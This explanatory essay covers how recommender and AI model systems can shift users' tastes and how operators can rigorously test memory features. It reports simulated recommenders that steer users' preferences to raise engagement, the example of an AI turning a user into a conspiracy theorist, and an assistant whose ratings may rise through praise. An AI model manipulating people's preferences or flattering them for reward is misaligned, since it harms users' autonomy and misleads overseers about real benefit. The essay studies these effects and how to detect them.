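*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated recommenders that could change their users' tastes. A short-sighted recommender maximized engagement with the next item, and a long-sighted one maximized engagement over the whole sequence. The paper scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

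| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender scored highest on engagement, the only one of the three scores available from an ordinary log. But judged by users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. It had steered most users towards one region of taste, where the experiment was designed so that people chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Adding the other two scores to the recommender's goal, as a penalty for shifting tastes, largely prevented this but somewhat reduced engagement.

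Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards changing people's tastes, so their result shows that the incentive can exist, but not how common it is. They also trained a model to anticipate shifts in taste from logs alone, and it worked almost as well as knowing the simulated users' true psychology. This doesn't contradict the example of the two worlds, because their method used logs from a mixture of different recommenders and assumed a known rule for how people with given tastes choose. Real operators would have to guess that rule.

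Language models can also play the users in such simulations. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The ratings may have risen only because the language model's training data included descriptions of the effect of repeated exposure.

### Evidence from real users

A field experiment from China is closer to how deployed systems behave. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied 200,000 users of a short-video app with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the app ran a campaign to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. A random half of these 200,000 users were eligible for the boost, which stopped for each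 user after they received one such video.

That week, eligible users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the others, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher. Only 18% of them had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other users.

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender learned about tastes users already had. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so its log had no record of their reactions. The campaign supplied this missing data, and the recommender adjusted. In support, they found that the feed shifted towards categories that celebrity fans already watched, such as games and anime, while time spent on live streams, which this recommender does not rank, stayed the same.

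Some details fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of the feed rose by 3.9% relative to its earlier level, but the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%. People who watch late at night may simply be shown more games. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category. The recommender may have become better at choosing videos within categories, or users may have come to like the app more, which the researchers can't fully rule out. Showing random videos to both groups after the campaign would have helped separate these explanations.

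Whichever explanation is right, a short campaign had the opposite of its intended effect on the system's behavior, and the effect lasted for weeks. If the recommender did learn a hidden taste, it became better at predicting its users while also keeping them up later.

Behaviour in a log may also change because people come to like something through repeated contact, which is called the mere exposure effect. *Ex2Vec* (2023) studies this effect among real users of music streaming. It uses new releases, which listeners are unlikely to know already, so growing interest is more likely to come from hearing the song on the service. But people mostly replay songs they already like, so the number of plays partly reflects their taste as well as influencing it.

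Users may also act strategically. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) concludes that users adapt their behaviour to shape what they will see later. Participants heard random songs in two five-minute sessions, and some knew that they would receive personalized recommendations afterwards. If someone skips a song they enjoy to avoid getting ten more like it, their recorded behaviour changes even though their taste hasn't.

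None of these studies measures how far a deployed recommender has moved people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of undesirable influence in practice. The Chinese experiment shows that a small change to a feed can have lasting effects, but it measured viewing, not what people wanted.

### Which changes in taste are legitimate

Even a perfect measurement of how users' tastes change would not show whether the change was bad. A tutor, for example, is supposed to change its user. Hardly anyone would call it manipulation if a student who found statistics pointless in September enjoyed it by June.

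*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for judging a system whose users' preferences change, and finds a serious weakness in each. Five of these standards cover most of the dispute.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | The system had not yet influenced it | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
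| The later self | People often judge better in hindsight | It approves of any change that wins the user over |
| The self that would have developed without the system | People change anyway | It gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring |
| The self after informed reflection | It corrects for ignorance and bias | Somebody has to decide what reflection would conclude |
| Every possible self | No self would prefer that the system had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

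In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates conspiracy content at first, so the first item lowers his satisfaction by 100 points. Seeing it makes him love such content, and each further item raises his satisfaction by 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Making systems short-sighted is not a general solution. A short-sighted system favors clickbait, for instance, because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

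Bob's conversion and the statistics course were both successes by the later self's standard, but both may have been wrong by the earlier self's. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob could seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change was legitimate. The difference probably lies in how the change came about. The student enrolled to learn, and the tutor offered reasons and exercises that the student could check. Bob hadn't agreed to any influence and might have resisted if he had known what the system was doing.

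But prior agreement doesn't settle every case. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant has to choose between respecting her ability to bind herself and respecting her ability to change her mind.

Informed reflection is the standard closest to considered interests, and it seems to handle Bob and the student correctly. But it brings back the worry about paternalism, because somebody has to say what a better-informed Alice would want. Even a correct answer can make the user unhappy. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant encourages him because he would endorse that ambition on reflection, he becomes a poet and comes to hate it.

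Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard will work everywhere, but they note that people help one another acceptably without one. An operator can do something similar by recording what users want at the start and asking them again later. A change in someone's viewing that fits both answers leaves little to dispute, but if it fits only the later one, somebody should examine how the system changed the person's mind.

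## How to show that the system caused the improvement

A change in what users want or do between two dates doesn't show what caused it. If an operator adds a memory for users' preferences and corrections fall over the year, the operator will probably credit the memory. To check, the operator needs to estimate what the same users would have done without the memory.

### What else moves a trend

The operator may have upgraded the underlying model in the same year, which would reduce errors whether or not the system had memory. After a few months, users have also learned to write fuller requests and stopped bringing tasks that the system does badly. The tasks also change with the time of year, for example from essays in November to exam revision in January.

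Novelty can raise use for a while. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com home page. For a random group of users, Microsoft replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%, but the rise shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers believe confused users kept pressing the button, hoping it would work as before, until they learned that it wouldn't. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

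An average can also rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose a system has 500 novices, 60% of them satisfied, and 500 experts, 80% of them satisfied, for an average of 70%. Then 300 novices leave, and 60% of the remaining 200 are satisfied:

(200 × 60% + 500 × 80%) / 700 = 74.3%

The average has risen by more than four points, although the system serves nobody better. Reporting novices and experts separately would show this, because their satisfaction rates are still 60% and 80%. But separate reporting wouldn't help if only dissatisfied novices left. If all 200 of them did, satisfaction among novices would rise from 60% to 100%, and the overall average would rise to 87.5%. The operator should therefore track everyone who started and report how many left.

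### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a random set of users who don't get the change. Suppose two random groups of students start at the same correction rate, and only one gets an assistant with memory. Both groups go through the same exams, price changes and model upgrades, so these can't explain a later difference between their correction rates.

| | Corrections per 100 tasks at the start | After six months | Fall |
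|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Without memory | 30 | 22 | 8 |

Memory accounts for 4 of the 12. Without a holdback group, the operator might have credited it with all 12. The other 8 come from better models, more practised users, easier tasks or some mixture, which this comparison can't separate. The 4 is a net effect that includes any changes memory causes in the users. If students stop explaining what they want because the assistant already knows, they get less practice at asking, and the 4 already reflects that loss.

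Random assignment doesn't stop people from leaving. If memory drives away students who find it intrusive, those who stay will report higher satisfaction than the full group would. For measures such as clicks or time spent, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest counting absent users as zeros, which keeps everyone in the comparison. This doesn't work for satisfaction, because an absent user hasn't given a rating of zero. The operator can at least check whether the two groups lose users at the same rate.

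A third group that gets the feature later can show whether the feature's effect depends on how long people have had it, as in Hohnhold and colleagues' ads experiments. In the simplest version that Sadeghi and colleagues describe, this group gets the feature in the second period, and the operator compares it with the group that has had the feature from the start.

If the system has memory, the early group has both more practice and more stored information than the late group. To separate their effects, the operator could hide the stored information from the system for a random part of the early group. If there were then 18 corrections per 100 tasks in the rest of the early group, 20 in the part with the information hidden and 22 in the late group, stored information and practice would each account for 2 fewer corrections per 100 tasks. However, users who rely on the memory might do worse for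 a while without it, which would make the stored information look more useful than it is.

### Switching memory on and off at random

An operator can also randomly turn memory on or off for each session, so that each user has sessions with and without it. This keeps differences between users, such as how generously they rate, from affecting the comparison, and it usually requires fewer people. But one session can affect the next. For example, a user who had to repeat a preference in one session may state it upfront in the next.

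*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied forty people who kept a diary by chatting with an AI companion over four months. It randomly assigned one of seven kinds of memory to each of 1,872 sessions. The simplest was a summary of earlier conversations, and the others added some or all of the original text. On standard tests of recall, the system scored 19.7% with the summary and 70.1% with the fullest memory. But satisfaction hardly differed, with every condition averaging within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary alone.

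This doesn't show that memory is useless, since every session included the summary. The richer memories also seldom had a chance to matter. Only about 3.5% of sessions had moments that visibly involved memory, such as a user writing "As I mentioned before". In sessions where the user referred to the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed that the assistant remembered. Even if memory caused this whole difference and a better memory turned every failure into a success, average satisfaction would rise by only 0.035 × 0.56 = 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 40,000 sessions per condition, but the analysis had about 180. An operator testing memory should therefore focus on occasions when it could matter.

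### Comparing users by length of use

Comparing new and long-standing users on the same day keeps the model and the season constant, and it needs no experiment. But if people who have used an assistant for a year correct it less than people who have used it for a week, the reason may be that they have had more practice or that they are the ones who stayed, rather than that the assistant has learned about them. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly warn that the users with the most days in an experiment are probably the most loyal. Following one intake of users from their first week, and comparing those who stayed with their own earlier records, removes the effect of people leaving but not the effect of practice.

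### Frozen memory and replayed conversations

Other designs leave out live users, so users' practice can't explain the improvement. One is to freeze the system's memory and give it new tasks, as in the TellOnce test.

Comparisons between frozen memories are fair only if the model stays the same. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on mental health support, froze an assistant's memory after 15 of 30 sessions with a simulated persona and checked later recommendations against that memory. The two memory systems ran with different models, so the differences can't be attributed to memory design alone, as the paper acknowledges.

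In a replay, the operator takes recorded conversations up to a certain message and has the old and new versions of the system each write the next reply. Both versions respond to the same user messages, so changes in users and tasks can't affect the result, and the operator can repeat the test after every upgrade. Sumida and colleagues built such a test from 72 moments in which a diary user had referred to the past. With the fullest memory, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about these moments correctly, but only 22.2% of its ordinary replies showed that it remembered, a gap that a recall test alone would have missed.

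Replay works for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message in the log responded to the old version's reply and may make no sense after the new one. Neither replay nor a frozen memory can show whether users are better off over time.

### PersonaMail's time savings

*PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports large time savings from a writing tool that learns how its users like to handle delicate emails. The tool stores a user's past edits and settings for particular recipients and situations, and offers them again later. Sixteen people each wrote one email with Google's Gemini and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail. The table gives average times in minutes and seconds.

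| | Describing the email | Revising it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Gmail | 6:02 | 9:22 | 15:24 |
| PersonaMail, first email | 10:21 | 7:30 | 17:51 |
| PersonaMail, later emails | 4:18 | 4:37 | 8:55 |

Participants' later emails with PersonaMail took half as long as their first and 42% less time than the one they wrote with Gemini. But everyone used the tools in the same order, and nobody used PersonaMail again with its stored preferences switched off. The three PersonaMail tasks were also deliberately similar. One participant wrote three refusals to people they were close to, and working out how to word the first would probably have made the next ones easier with any tool.

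Some of the saving very likely comes from the system. In the later emails, people worked with about 11 settings on average but changed fewer than two of them, because PersonaMail had filled in the rest. They made a third of their revisions by reusing an earlier edit with one click. However, Yao and colleagues credit part of the faster revision to growing familiarity with the tool. Growing trust may also have contributed, since checking less saves time whether or not the system has learned anything. One participant described answering carefully the first time, checking quickly the second and trusting the system more the third.

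The study therefore shows that people became about nine minutes faster, but not how much of that time the stored preferences saved. The 42% is even harder to interpret, because it compares practised use of PersonaMail with a single attempt using Gemini. Having half the participants write their later emails with an empty memory would have helped separate the effect of stored preferences from that of practice. If that group had taken 12 minutes, for example, practice would account for 5:51 of the 8:56 saved, and stored preferences for the other 3:05.

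### How many cases a test needs

Small improvements require large samples. To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell a recurrence rate of 10% from one of 8%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 opportunities per group. A more cautious version, which allows for the fact that repeats come in whole numbers, gives about 3,300. Telling 10% from 5% takes fewer than 500.

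These figures assume that the opportunities are independent. In practice one user's opportunities resemble each other, because the same person brings similar tasks and words corrections in similar ways. If each user supplies m opportunities that correlate at ρ, the operator must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 opportunities per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 3,300 opportunities needed in each group become 9,570, from about 480 users. Collecting more opportunities from each user helps less and less. At that correlation, the test needs at least 330 users per group, no matter how many opportunities each one supplies.

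Chances to repeat a corrected mistake can also be rare. In the diary study, about one user message in 73 involved memory. If these chances were equally rare, each group would need about 700,000 messages to produce 9,570 of them.

### Learning from simulated feedback

Collecting that much data from people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use simulated users. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used them to test whether feedback on some tasks helps a system with others. They took tasks from 11 public datasets, ranging from legal summaries to stories, and set aside a fifth of the tasks for testing. For the rest, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote answers, and a larger model playing the user commented on them. Each memory system stored these exchanges, then attempted the test tasks. The table shows average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

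| What the system had | General tasks | Academic tasks | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.2 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Plain search over past sessions | 65.8 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
| A-Mem | 62.4 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | – | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| MemoryOS | 58.9 | 62.1 | 42.9 |

The purpose-built memory systems A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS mostly did worse than no memory. Plain search did slightly better. Ai and colleagues also tested three other forms of search. Across all these methods, a system with memory beat the one without in only 6 of 20 comparisons.

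The feedback did contain useful information, since the model's scores rose on most of the datasets when it answered the same question again with the comments in view. Applying a lesson to a new task was harder, as with the agents in *PRECEPT* that fixed security flaws and then reintroduced them. Ai and colleagues suggest that the purpose-built systems treat feedback as facts to store rather than as advice about how to do a task.

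The simulated users in this test were unusually well informed, because the researchers gave them the reference answer or scoring criteria where a dataset had them. Ai and colleagues had people compare 200 of the simulated comments with comments by hired writers. The judges split evenly on which sounded more natural, and found the simulated comment more relevant in 59.5% of cases. Ai and colleagues take this as support for the simulation, but comments that are more relevant than human ones also differ from them. The hired writers also worked from evaluation criteria that ordinary users don't have.

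*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn a user's preferences over 20 sessions. It simulated 100 users, each with three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply. In each session, the user brought a new problem in mathematics, logic, medicine or general knowledge. After each session, agents with memory wrote notes on the user's preferences. The table compares each model with and without memory.

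| Model | Problems solved | Times per session the user had to insist on a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% → 46.4% | 2.98 → 1.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% → 45.5% | 3.00 → 2.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% → 35.5% | 2.63 → 2.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% → 35.2% | 2.67 → 2.62 |

Mehri and colleagues also measured the gap between the results with and without memory at each session number. For Llama-3.3-70B, the reduction in user effort grew fastest over the first five sessions and then levelled off. A gap that widens as the notes accumulate is better evidence of learning than a single average. Users of the best agent still had to insist on a preference about twice per session.

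The rise in problems solved is less informative, because the rules of the simulation make it more likely. Simulated users learned nothing from a reply that went against their preferences, even a correct one, and spent the turn restating what they wanted. Real people can often use a correct answer in a style they dislike, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. Real people may also only hint at their preferences, whereas the simulated users stated them outright.

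A study with 19 people had a similar result. On coding problems, the median conversation with memory shortened from 8 turns in the first session to 6 in the third, while without memory it lengthened from 8 to 10. Memory therefore seems to have saved 4 turns by the third session, although comparing only the first and third sessions with memory would have shown a saving of 2. The participants were partly acting, since they adopted preferences for the study and made sure the agents followed them.

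### Simulated users compared with real ones

Two studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, with people. In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the easiest.

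The simulated customers gave more details at once and complained less than people did. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give the agent higher ratings. GPT-5.1 rated it much higher than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done.

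In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that results also depend on which model plays the user. The same agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An operator that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake that difference of roughly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks on which the agent succeeded with a simulated customer 50% of the time on average, and had people take the customer's place. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White American speakers of standard English, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore about right on average for the first group but overestimated success for the second. Even for the first group, it underestimated success on the hardest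 tasks. Part of that error may be chance, since they classed a task as hardest after only five failed runs.

A simulator needs more than instructions to behave like a person. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. Telling the simulator to be terse, or even showing it real examples, changed the length, but its messages were still easy to tell from human ones. Changing the model's weights removed the difference.

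Comparing memory with no memory on the same simulated users cancels some of these errors, but not all. The simulation can exaggerate the benefit of memory if simulated users spell out their preferences more fully than real users would. It can also hide the benefit if they include every detail in each request, which leaves less for memory to add. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

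### A plan for a study assistant

Suppose a university runs an assistant that helps students revise, and wants to know whether a new feature that remembers their corrections makes the assistant better. A typical correction is "use the notation from our lecture notes". The university could test this over one term as follows.

1. It fixes the measures in advance. They are the recurrence rate, the average answer to a rating question in randomly chosen sessions, and marks in a later quiz. It also sets a limit on over-application. If it looked at ten independent measures instead, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%.
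2. It randomly gives half of 1,000 students the memory and applies any model upgrade to both groups on the same day. The quiz determines the number of students, because detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 per group and some students will miss it. The group without memory provides the baseline incidence rate.
3. It has people check a sample. A language model finds corrections and later opportunities, and two people label 300 sessions without knowing the group or what the model found. If the model misses more repeats in one group, the university adjusts the rates. It also counts how often students restate an old correction in advance, since this prevents the mistake without any help from memory.
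4. It measures a delayed outcome. Three weeks after the term, students take a quiz with new questions and no AI. The university invites everyone it assigned, including those who stopped using the assistant.
5. It decides before the test what to do if the measures disagree.

| Recurrence | Ratings | Quiz | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up or unchanged | Up | Keep the memory and report that students learn more with it |
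| Down | Down | Up | Keep the memory and ask students what they dislike |
| Down | Any | Unchanged | Keep the memory, but claim only that it prevents repeated mistakes |
| Unchanged | Up | Unchanged | Don't claim that the assistant learns from corrections, and find out what students liked |
| Any | Any | Down | Switch the memory off |

For any other combination, or if over-application exceeds its limit, the university delays the decision and reads a sample of conversations. It also has to define "unchanged", because a test that finds no difference may just have been too small. It could call recurrence unchanged if the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more.

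Suppose 400 students in each group supply 10 opportunities each, again with a correlation of 0.1, and recurrence is 29% with memory and 30% without. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so recurrence counts as unchanged. If ratings rise from 4.0 to 4.2 and quiz marks stay within a range also set in advance by the university, the fourth row of the table applies. The university might read the highly rated answers and find that the assistant now mentions students' past successes and praises their progress. It could then test a version that keeps the memory but drops the praise, to see whether the higher ratings disappear.
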